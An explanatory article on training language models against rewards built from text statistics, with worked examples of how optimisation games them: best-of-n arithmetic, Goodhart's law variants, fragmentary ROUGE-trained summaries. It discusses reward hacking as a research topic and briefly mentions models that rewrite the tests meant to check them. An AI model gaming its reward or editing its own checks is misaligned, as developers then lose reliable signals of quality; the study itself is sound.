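# Rewards built from text statistics: how models game them, and whether fluency constraints help

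## What is a reward built from text statistics?

A reward built from text statistics is a score that a short program computes from countable features of a text. Developers train a language model to raise this score. A text statistic is a number that a fixed rule gives for any text, such as mean sentence length or commas per 100 words. Some developers reward the model for raising or lowering a single statistic. Others reward it for getting close to a target profile, which is a set of values for several statistics, usually measured on human writing.

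Researchers have trained models on scores of this kind to make health answers easier to read, to adapt replies to people with weak reading skills, and to make machine-written fiction resemble published novels on the surface. The scores don't measure these goals directly. For example, the program counts syllables when the researchers want an answer that a patient can follow.

### How a language model produces text

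A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are mostly words and pieces of words. In an example from the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "blue" and "clear" are likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", but "refrigerator" is not. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

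A program writes text by sampling from these probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin picture a line from 0 to 1 on which each word occupies a stretch as long as its probability. In a crude model that uses only overall word frequencies, "the" takes up 0.06 of the line and "polyphonic" 0.0000018. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, prints the word whose stretch contains it, and repeats. A modern model does the same, but the stretches change after every token. One prompt can therefore produce many different responses, and training on a reward depends on that variety.

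### Training on a reward

A reward is a number that some procedure assigns to a finished response. Policy-gradient methods (the "policy" is the model being trained) adjust the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable.

A common version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a step in which the model generates several candidate responses to one question, and the update weights each candidate by its reward relative to the others. Suppose four candidates score 0.90, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.70 and their standard deviation is about 0.146. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives weights of +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The update makes the tokens of the top response much more likely, those of the runner-up slightly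 more likely, and those of the other two less likely. The procedure then repeats with another prompt, often thousands of times.

GRPO needs only the final score, so any program that returns a number can serve as a reward. A comma count works even though it jumps from 7 to 8 and so has no slope to trace back into the model's parameters. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the updates the same size whatever the scale of the reward, as Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out in *PoEM*, a method for predicting what such training will produce. Four candidates with rewards between 0.97 and 0.99 can push the model as hard as four between 0.2 and 0.9.

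A score of this sort is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for a quality that nobody measures directly during training. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, also call automatic metrics in general proxies, since a metric such as similarity to a human-written text measures the quality of the output only indirectly. Gaming means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings better text. The proxy reward may keep rising after that point, so finding it takes an independent judgement of quality, made by people or another model and not used in training. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, regard over-optimisation as a risk of any imperfect reward, and their standard example is the drift towards longer and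 longer answers.

### Perplexity and distance from a reference model

Developers often add a fluency term to the reward, hoping to keep the text well formed. This term is computed from a language model's probabilities, usually as a function of perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the text's tokens.

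Take a text of four tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. The calculation runs:

- negative natural logarithms: 0.69, 2.30, 1.61 and 4.61
- sum: 9.21
- average over four tokens: 2.30
- exponential of the average: 10

Jurafsky and Martin define perplexity equivalently, as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a text with N tokens. The product of the four probabilities is 0.0001, its inverse is 10,000, and the fourth root of that is again 10. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Much of the perplexity comes from the last token. If its probability had been 0.5 instead of 0.01, the perplexity would have been 3.8.

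Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored the same 1.5 million words of test text with each. A model that ignored the preceding words gave a perplexity of 962, one that used the previous word gave 170, and one that used the previous two gave 109.

KL divergence, by contrast, compares two models, here the model being trained and a reference model, which is a frozen language model that is usually the starting point of training. The estimate comes from texts sampled from the trained model. It is the average of each text's log probability under the trained model minus its log probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the trained model produces more text to which the reference model gives low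 probability.

A KL penalty multiplies this divergence by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward. Hamidieh and colleagues train models to maximise average reward with this penalty. *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025), which trains models to answer harmful posts in language suited to the reader's literacy, sets the coefficient at 0.2.

### What the common statistics count

This sentence will serve as an example for counting: "When the rain stopped, the two boys walked back to the harbour, and their father met them."

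| Statistic | What the program counts | Value for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence length | words divided by sentences | 17 |
| Mean word length | letters divided by words | 4.2 |
| Type-token ratio | different words divided by all words | 15 ÷ 17 = 0.88 |
| Comma rate | commas per 100 words | 11.8 |
| Word frequency | how common each word is in a large collection of texts | depends on the collection |
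| Flesch-Kincaid grade | words per sentence and syllables per word, in a weighted sum | 4.2 |
| BLEU | share of the text's word sequences that also occur in a reference text | needs a reference |
| ROUGE | share of a reference text's word sequences that the text reproduces | needs a reference |

The type-token ratio falls as a text grows, because common words repeat. The single sentence has a ratio of 0.88. Li and colleagues report 0.58 for human-written story passages of roughly 300 words. Shakespeare's works have a ratio of 0.03, with 29,066 different words out of 884,647 by Jurafsky and Martin's count. A target for the ratio therefore makes sense only for texts of about the same length.

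Word frequency needs a scale, since the commonest words are about a million times as frequent as rare ones. Cemri, Çukur and Koç (2022), in *Unsupervised Simplification of Legal Texts*, use the Zipf scale:

Zipf value = log₁₀((F + 1) ÷ (W + N)) + 3

Here F is how often the word occurs in the collection, W is the size of the collection in millions of words, and N is the number of different words in millions. Each one-point increase means a word is ten times as frequent. In a collection of film and television subtitles, "beanstalk" scores 3, which is about once per million words, "muffin" scores 4, "bedroom" 5 and "and" 7. A word's score depends heavily on the collection. Cemri and colleagues identify legal jargon by looking for words that score much higher in 27,000 US Supreme Court cases than in the subtitles. They also use word length as a sign of simplicity, because longer words tend to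 be rarer.

BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with a reference, a text that people have written or approved for the same task. Both count n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference, combines these shares for runs of one to four words, and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE comes from summarisation. One variant, ROUGE-L, instead measures the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. *PG-CE* (2025), a study of controlled text generation, uses it to check how much of the content survives. For "the boys walked to the harbour" and "the boys ran to the harbour", that series is five words long out of six. BLEU and ROUGE are the only scores in the table that depend on word order. They require a reference for every item, and Ito and colleagues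 note that many tasks need several, because the same information can be worded equally well in many ways.

### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

Of all these statistics the Flesch-Kincaid grade has perhaps the most direct claim to measure something readers care about. It estimates the US school grade a person needs to have reached to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

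The harbour sentence has 17 words and 19 syllables, so its grade is 6.63 + 13.19 − 15.59, or 4.2.

The weights come from a US Navy study. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) gave 531 enlisted personnel a reading test, then showed each person nine of 18 passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage counted as suitable for a given grade if half the readers at that grade restored at least 35 percent of the missing words. A regression on the resulting grades produced the formula.

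In Kincaid and colleagues' results, the readability formula's grade differs from the tested grade by an average of 2.1 grades, and only five of the 18 passages fall within one grade. That looks worse than their description of readability formulas as accurate to within one grade level. A passage on the construction of rope, for example, tested at 16.1, but the formula gives 11.8. The formula's weights were fitted to these same passages, so there is little reason to expect a closer fit elsewhere. Ito and colleagues also advise caution with readability formulas because they can give misleading results.

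The 1975 report also contains an early remark on gaming, although it does not use the word. Kincaid and colleagues observe that when a formula includes sentence length, a writer revising a text can simply cut sentences in two. Replacing the second comma of the harbour sentence with a full stop lowers the average sentence length from 17 to 8.5 and the grade from 4.2 to 0.9, although every word is the same and the reader has gained almost nothing. Kincaid and colleagues still kept sentence length in the formula because it helped on ordinary text. Adding it to a closely related formula raised the share of variation in difficulty explained from 42 to 58 percent. A statistic can be a decent predictor of quality in texts whose writers weren't trying to change it, and still be very easy to change without improving the text.

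Other readability measures use similar statistics. Flesch reading ease, the older formula that the Navy team reworked, uses the same two averages, but a higher score means easier text. The Dale-Chall formula counts difficult words, the Gunning fog index counts complex words, and the Coleman-Liau index uses characters instead of syllables.

The name of such a reward may not accurately describe what it measures. Hamidieh and colleagues trained small models on 20 rewards that a program can compute from text, and they publish the rule behind each. "Formality" is mean word length, minus ten times the rate of contractions, minus five times the rate of "I", "me" and similar pronouns. "Adverb density" is the share of words that end in -ly, so "family" counts as an adverb and "often" does not. "Personal narrative" is the share of words that are first-person pronouns or end in -ed, which includes "bed"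 and "need". Crude rules do no harm when the purpose is to predict the outcome of training on a given rule, as it is in this study. But anyone who used the formality reward to get formal prose would be relying on longer words and fewer contractions to produce the other features of formal writing.

### Why people use them

The simplest reason to build a reward from text statistics is cost. To train a model to continue stories, Li and colleagues used 2,290 story openings and had the model write sixteen candidates for each, so one pass through the set requires 36,640 scores. Ito and colleagues say human evaluation is more convincing than any computed metric, but it isn't feasible at that volume, and even collecting reference texts is expensive. A program can count the commas in 36,640 passages in seconds, without annotators.

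The usual alternative is a second language model acting as judge. Ito and colleagues report that small changes in the judge's instructions can alter its ratings and that judges tend to favour longer texts. A counter always returns the same number for the same text. Li and colleagues found that their judge was good at assessing content and writing quality but much less reliable on measurable properties such as sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation rates. They therefore added a small piece of code to the reward to compute these properties exactly. Such code can measure sentence length, but it can't determine whether 17 words per sentence is a good target.

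People can also inspect a reward of this kind. If the score drops, a developer can look up which statistic moved and by how much, and anyone can read the rule and dispute it. Developers use similar code for simple pass-or-fail style checks.

Researchers seldom base a reward on a single statistic. *RephQA* (2025), a study of public-health question answering, rewards both a Flesch-Kincaid grade close to 6 and a low proportion of professional terms. *Speaking at the Right Level* gives half the weight to readability within a chosen band, such as a Flesch reading ease of 80 to 100 for readers with low literacy, and half to a language model's estimate of how well the reply suits the user. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) combines a reward for the strength of a style across the sentence with another based on the distribution of words.

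### From a target profile to a score

A profile has to become one number before a model can train on it. Here is a simple way to do that with three statistics. The targets are close to the averages that Li and colleagues report for human story passages (17.08 words per sentence, 7.74 commas per 100 words, and a type-token ratio of 0.58). The standard deviations, which measure how much human texts typically vary, are invented for illustration.

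| Statistic | Target | Standard deviation | Candidate | Deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence length | 17 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Commas per 100 words | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.75 |

The deviation for each statistic is the absolute difference between the candidate's value and the target, divided by the standard deviation. This puts words, commas and ratios on one scale. The candidate is one standard deviation off on each statistic. A statistic's score is 1 minus a quarter of its deviation, falling to zero at four or more deviations. The reward is the average of the three scores, so the candidate's reward is 0.75. Li and colleagues' reward works in broadly the same way, but uses twelve statistics and a more lenient curve.

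Quite different texts can get the same 0.75. A candidate with short sentences, many commas and varied vocabulary (13, 10 and 0.63) also gets it, because the reward depends on the size of each miss and not its direction. So does a candidate that hits two targets exactly but has 14 commas per 100 words. Its scores are 1, 1 and 0.25, and averaging them lets the two exact hits offset the large miss.

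A score of 1.00 is no more informative about whether anyone can read the text. Imagine a well-written passage of 850 words in 50 sentences, with 68 commas and 493 different words. It has 17 words per sentence, 8 commas per 100 words and a type-token ratio of 0.58, so it matches the profile exactly. Now shuffle the words within each sentence and leave the punctuation where it was. If the harbour sentence were one of the fifty, it might come out like this:

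"Them harbour two the, met back when father the boys to stopped, rain their walked the and."

The shuffled sentence still has 17 words, two commas and 15 different words. The counts for the other 49 sentences are also unchanged, and the whole passage still contains 493 different words. It still scores 1.00, but nobody can read it. Broken text that scores well is called degenerate output. Mean word length, word frequency and the Flesch-Kincaid grade are also unchanged, because they are all sums or averages over words and sentences, which don't depend on word order. The words of the harbour sentence alone can be arranged in about 59 trillion different ways. All of them get the same reward, though only a tiny fraction are English.

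The profile fixes how many words, commas and different words a text contains in proportion to its length. It doesn't constrain word order or meaning, so a text can match the profile and still be false. For example, if a leaflet tells patients to swallow one tablet before breakfast and another after dinner, swapping "before" and "after" keeps the grammar correct and every count the same, but makes the advice wrong.

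A freshly trained language model would almost never produce the shuffled passage, however. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a language model assigns a much higher probability to an ordinary sentence than to the same words in a jumbled order. GRPO can only strengthen responses that the model samples, and if the readable and shuffled versions appeared in the same group, their equal scores would give them equal weights. The statistics therefore neither encourage nor discourage jumbled text. At the start of training, the readability of the output depends entirely on the model's initial probabilities, which training then changes.

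## Why does raising the score eventually make the text worse?

Raising the score often improves the text at first but later makes it worse. Many different texts can have the same score, and the score correlates with quality only in the kinds of text that people, or the starting model, usually write. Strong optimisation moves beyond those kinds to whatever text scores highest.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes rewards as lossy compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same reward. Text statistics discard most of the information in a passage. A 300-word passage drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10¹²⁰⁰ forms. Twelve statistics with 100 distinguishable values each have only 10²⁴ combinations, so each combination covers an average of 10¹¹⁷⁶ passages. A good passage shares its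 score with its own shuffled versions and with a vast amount of other text that nobody would want.

Developers pick statistics that tend to go with good writing in ordinary text. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true goal under a "base policy", meaning ordinary behaviour before any optimisation. In one of their cases, a traffic simulator, average speed looks like a sensible reward because higher speeds normally go with shorter commutes. Self-driving cars trained on it blocked the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. Human drivers hardly ever stop on the ramps, so ordinary traffic had never exposed the flaw. Similarly, people who average 17 words per sentence nearly always use verbs, so a developer looking at their writing would see no need to count verbs.

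Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model against a small reward model, using a larger one as a stand-in for true quality. The two scores were correlated on the starting model's output, but unrestrained training on the small model's score lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16.

### The forms of Goodhart's law

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the slogan covers. The regressional and extremal forms matter most for text statistics, and only the extremal form explains why quality falls.

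In the regressional form, the score equals quality plus random noise. A text with a very high score probably has both high quality and lucky noise, so its quality tends to fall short of its score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the item. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the shortfall when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed:

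expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When quality and error have equal variances, a text that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than average, and one that scores 6 points above is 3 points better. Half of the apparent gain is error, but texts with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that such noise can't make quality fall, although *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors with heavy enough tails can. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form of Goodhart's law unavoidable with any inexact measure.

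The extremal form occurs when selection pushes texts into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. In one of the two ways Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the measure was a simplification that worked well enough over the range observed. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, is a linear formula fitted to Navy training manuals, and the grade it gives keeps falling long after sentences have become too short to be informative. A text made entirely of one-syllable, one-word sentences ("Rain. Stop. Boys. Walk.") gets a grade of 0.39 + 11.8 − 15.59, or −3.4.

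The other way is a change of regime, as when an instrument gives wrong readings in wind faster than it was built for. Sentence length probably has such a boundary too. Cutting sentences from 30 words to 15 mostly means separating clauses, but cutting them from five to two means dropping subjects and verbs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, relates the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

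Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form arises when someone changes a measure without changing the thing it reflects, as when a teacher alters test scores. Splitting a sentence at a comma to lower its readability grade is similar. The adversarial form requires an agent with its own goals, such as the people in colonial India who are said to have bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for this. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues includes models that rewrite the tests meant to check them. But a sentence-length reward can lead a model to write fragments even if the model has no such goals.

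### Which proxies can be gamed at all?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if a change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In its introductory example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that matter equally to its owner. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because a plan with a higher score never leaves fewer rooms clean. Rewarding it for only the attic is not safe, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving things out of the reward is harmless here as long as the omitted things together matter less than any single thing included.

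The requirement is much stricter for a language model, because the model produces a mixture of texts and training can adjust the proportions. Even a score that ranks every text correctly can be hackable. Suppose three texts score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and their qualities are 5, 7 and 7.5. A model that always writes the middle text has an average score of 0.8 and an average quality of 7. A model that writes the worst text 45 percent of the time and the best one 55 percent of the time has a higher average score, 0.82, but a lower average quality, 6.4.

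Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, over all possible mixtures of behaviours, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank the mixtures exactly as true quality does and constant rewards, which score everything the same. In practice, the score would have to rise in fixed proportion to quality, and no combination of comma rates and word lengths does that. When a developer chooses from a finite list of fixed behaviours, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist, but gradient training doesn't choose from such a list.

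This is a strict standard, and Laidlaw and colleagues consider it too restrictive to be useful. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They cite an earlier experiment that tested hand-built proxies in nine settings and found that optimisation led to gaming in five. The theorem therefore establishes that nearly every proxy can be hacked, but not how soon optimisation will lead to hacking.

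### A worked example: the best of n samples

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. In an example with invented numbers, a model produces three kinds of output, with quality rated from 0 to 10.

| Kind of text | Probability | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.900 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Well matched to the profile | 0.099 | 0.8 | 7 |
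| Fragments | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1 |

In 99.9 percent of this model's output, a higher score means better text, so a developer who read a few hundred samples would probably approve of the score.

Plain text wins only if all n samples are plain, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. Fragments win if at least one of the samples is a fragment text, with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Well-matched text wins in the remaining cases, with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. For n = 10 the calculation runs:

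- plain: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- fragments: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.010
- well matched: 0.990 − 0.349 = 0.641
- expected quality: 0.349 × 5 + 0.641 × 7 + 0.010 × 1 = 6.2

The same steps give the other rows:

| n | Plain | Well matched | Fragments | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.62 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 6.2 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.82 | 6.4 |
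| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.93 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The score never falls as the number of samples, n, increases, but quality peaks at about 6.7 when n is 34. From n = 358 onwards, the selected text is worse on average than a single random sample. Mild optimisation helps because ten samples usually include a well-matched text and rarely include fragments. A kind of text with probability p starts to appear regularly as n approaches 1/p, which is 1,000 for fragments. Fragments score higher than any other text, so they are selected whenever they appear.

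The average also doesn't show how many outputs are broken. Expected quality is higher at n = 100 than at n = 10, but nearly one output in ten is now broken.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a similar example with five outputs and qualities between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, expected quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10 because a rare, poor output is selected more and more often. The shape of this curve depends on which outputs are scored wrongly. When Wahi uses a score whose worst mistake is on the most common output, quality declines from the start.

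Khalaf and colleagues list four ways quality can change as optimisation increases: it can improve steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or decline steadily. They state a theorem that quality under best-of-n can change direction at most once. The theorem holds for three kinds of text but fails for four. For example, if four kinds of text, in ascending order of score, have probabilities of 0.9, 0.099, 0.00099 and 0.00001 and qualities of 5, 3, 7 and 1, expected quality falls from 4.8 at n = 1 to 3.2 at n = 50, rises to 6.7 at n = 5,000, then falls to 1.0 at n = 1,000,000. So even a recovery after an early dip is weak evidence of how stronger optimisation will affect quality.

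### What changes when the model trains on the score

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, so if the developer stops selecting, fragments again appear in only one response in a thousand. Gradient training changes the model's probabilities, and each step builds on the last.

This effect compounds quickly over repeated rounds. Suppose, as an idealisation, that after each round of best-of-10 the model learns to produce each kind of text exactly as often as that kind won. Fragments would go from 0.1 percent of outputs to 1.0 percent after one round, 9.5 percent after two, 63 percent after three and over 99.9 percent after four. A single round of best-of-n gives the same percentages for n = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, but four rounds of best-of-10 need only 40 samples per prompt. Real training steps are smaller and noisier.

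GRPO also gives rare high scorers an especially strong push. In a group of sixteen candidates with fourteen plain texts, one well-matched text and one fragment text, the mean score is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.105. The weights are therefore −0.36 for each plain text, +1.54 for the well-matched text and +3.44 for the fragment text. Such groups would be uncommon at first, but at a rate of one in a thousand, fragments would appear about 37 times in a single pass through a training set the size of the story-writing one described earlier.

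Training can also reach text that sampling would never find. As Wahi points out, a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, but a sequence may be so improbable that no practical number of samples would include it. If sentence fragments had a probability of one in a trillion, best-of-n would almost never sample them. A model trained to shorten its sentences could still learn to write fragments in stages, going from 17 words to 14, then to 10, then to five, because at each stage slightly shorter sentences are common enough to be sampled and rewarded. Without these intermediate stages, training would be as unlikely as sampling to find fragments.

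Gao and colleagues measured how far best-of-n and reinforcement learning move from the starting model. Under best-of-n, KL divergence from that model grows roughly with the logarithm of n and reaches only about 10 at n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grows approximately with the square of the number of steps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also describes best-of-n as staying close to the starting model unless n grows exponentially.

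Training isn't always the worse method, however. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy reward instead of equal divergence, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in quality. Training is dangerous because it can go past the peak with little extra compute, and the damage is then in the model itself.

### Hand-chosen statistics and learned reward models

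Much of this evidence comes from learned reward models, networks trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Gao and colleagues studied them in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which responses it would score higher. When they optimised responses for a smaller model's score, the score from the large model rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem.

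Later reward models still have exploitable biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured responses with lists and similar structure 89.5 percent of the time and wordier responses 60.1 percent of the time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested. Some developers had trained theirs not to favour long answers, which could make the models prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

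Researchers had to find these faults by experiment. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used counterfactual tests, which alter a feature of a response to see whether the preference changes, and found six likely ways to game a reward model. These include redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Few people would have predicted the last of these, and the list may be incomplete.

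A developer can find the blind spots of a text statistic, such as word order and truth, by reading its formula before training begins. The measurement also stays accurate. A learned reward model may misjudge an unfamiliar kind of text, but a program counts the commas in a word list as accurately as those in a novel. The text gets worse because the count stops tracking quality.

A developer who knows about a blind spot can look for it in the output, but that knowledge doesn't change the reward used in training. Text statistics also have far larger blind spots than learned reward models. A learned reward model at least takes word order and meaning as input, and it usually takes considerable optimisation to reach nonsense that it scores highly, though Laidlaw and colleagues note that this does eventually happen. A profile of counts gives shuffled text full marks from the beginning.

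### Would a good enough profile leave no room for gaming?

A profile of counts omits whether the text makes sense, which matters more than everything it includes. The scores in these examples are crude, and adding well-chosen targets would exclude more bad text, but bad writing could still match because the profile would still have this omission. A reward can omit something and still be safe, as the cleaning robot's was, but that reward omitted only one room out of three.

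Suppose we add a statistic to the profile in the best-of-n example, and it catches 99 out of 100 fragment texts. Only one response in 100,000 is then broken and still scores 1.0, and well-matched text replaces the rest. Best-of-n now takes about a hundred times as many samples before quality drops below the starting level, but under the idealised training described above, broken text takes over only two rounds later. Adding more statistics wouldn't eliminate the gaps either, because by the earlier count, even 100 statistics would leave an average of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ passages for each combination of values.

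A text can have ordinary values on every statistic and still be very unusual, which the objection also overlooks. Human writing varies, so under the three-statistic reward from the previous section a typical human passage would miss each target by about 0.8 standard deviations and score about 0.8. If twelve statistics varied independently and followed normal distributions, only about one human text in 15 trillion would come within a tenth of a standard deviation of every target. Real statistics are correlated, so the true figure is less extreme. Still, training a model towards a perfect score pushes it towards combinations of values that almost no human text has, even though each average looks normal.

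This makes it hard to establish that a profile is good enough. Checking whether good existing texts score highest may not be enough. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that this kind of check can't show whether a repair to a reward works. On a fixed collection of texts, a repair that works can produce exactly the same results as one that moves the gaming to another feature, even if the checker knows the true quality of every text. In one of their experiments, a penalty on length made answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate. They reviewed 30 published works on such repairs and found none that reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. Getting that evidence requires optimising a model against the repaired reward and measuring features of its output that the repair didn't target.

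## What do gamed outputs look like?

Text that games a score is usually broken in a way that the score doesn't measure. If a reward counts words shared with a reference text, a model can drift towards sentences without verbs. If it checks for keywords, a model can end up just listing them. For each score, the table shows the kinds of degenerate output that researchers have reported.

| Degenerate output | Score that let it through | What the score leaves out |
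|---|---|---|
| Sentence fragments | ROUGE-L, Flesch-Kincaid grade | whether each sentence is complete |
| Cut-off endings | ROUGE-2 | whether the text finishes |
| Repetition and padding | ROUGE-L, minimum word counts | whether a passage adds anything new |
| Keyword stuffing | keyword checks | whether the keywords form part of a sentence |
| Lost content | format and keyword checks | whether the text answers the question |
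| Stray symbols | a model judge's rating | apparently, small blemishes in a good text |

Real outputs often belong in several rows at once.

### Fragments and cut-off endings

The best-documented example dates from 2017 and involves a much weaker model than those in use now. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, to summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They compared three ways of training it:

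- Likelihood only: training raised the probability of each word of a human-written summary, given the article and the summary's earlier words.
- Reward only: starting from the likelihood-trained model, the program produced two summaries of each article, one by sampling and one by always taking the most probable next word. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L score, the update made it more probable. If it had the lower score, the update made it less probable.
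- Mixed: training combined the two.

Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written the summary was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). They did not know which model had produced which summary. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L appear here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
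|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores got the worst human ratings on both questions. Its most common fault was a run of short, truncated sentences towards the end of a summary. For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button failing to start the Bahrain Grand Prix, the reward-only summary opens with two good sentences, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-only summary and 44.00 for the mixed one.

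Simple arithmetic shows how fragments can pay. Paulus and colleagues report ROUGE as an F-score, which takes into account both how much of the summary matches the reference and how much of the reference the summary covers:

F = 2 × matching words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the summary and the reference have 50 words each and 20 of them match, so F is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.400. Adding one word to the summary raises F to 0.416 if the word matches and lowers it to 0.396 if it doesn't. The possible gain is four times the possible loss, so adding any word with more than a one-in-five chance of matching raises the expected score. In a news summary, "in", "and" and "the" are likely to pass that threshold, even when they aren't part of a sentence.

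Paulus and colleagues also tried a ROUGE-2 reward, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence. The same arithmetic probably explains part of this. The models' ROUGE-2 scores were around 16 out of 100, and at that level an extra word pair is worth adding if it has even an 8 percent chance of matching. The reward therefore gives little incentive to stop before the limit, and it doesn't measure whether the last sentence is complete.

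### What the mixed objective repaired

The mixed version minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

mixed loss = 0.9984 × reward loss + 0.0016 × likelihood loss

Paulus and colleagues knew that a model could game ROUGE, and they expected a language-modelling objective to keep the summaries natural. They gave the likelihood loss a weight of 0.0016, mainly to compensate for the difference in size between it and the reward loss. Adding it raised readability from 4.18 under reward-only training to 7.04, and the mixed model kept a little over half of the reward-only model's ROUGE-1 gain.

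This likelihood loss measures how well the model predicts summaries that people wrote. The model can't improve it by making its own output more predictable, as it could with a fluency term in the reward that scores that output by perplexity.

Better readability didn't guarantee accuracy, which neither the mixed loss nor the likelihood-only loss measures. The mixed summary of the Button article is in complete sentences, but one of them says that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races are those since two other drivers, Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, collided. The likelihood-only summary also includes a made-up visit by Button to Azerbaijan.

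### Gains that readers don't notice

Training on a text statistic can also raise the score without visibly affecting quality. Google's engineers reported a case in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), where they trained translation models on likelihood and then used reinforcement learning to raise BLEU. The average BLEU score of a single model rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but slipped from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German.

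People then rated French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The neural translations came from ensembles of eight models.

| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

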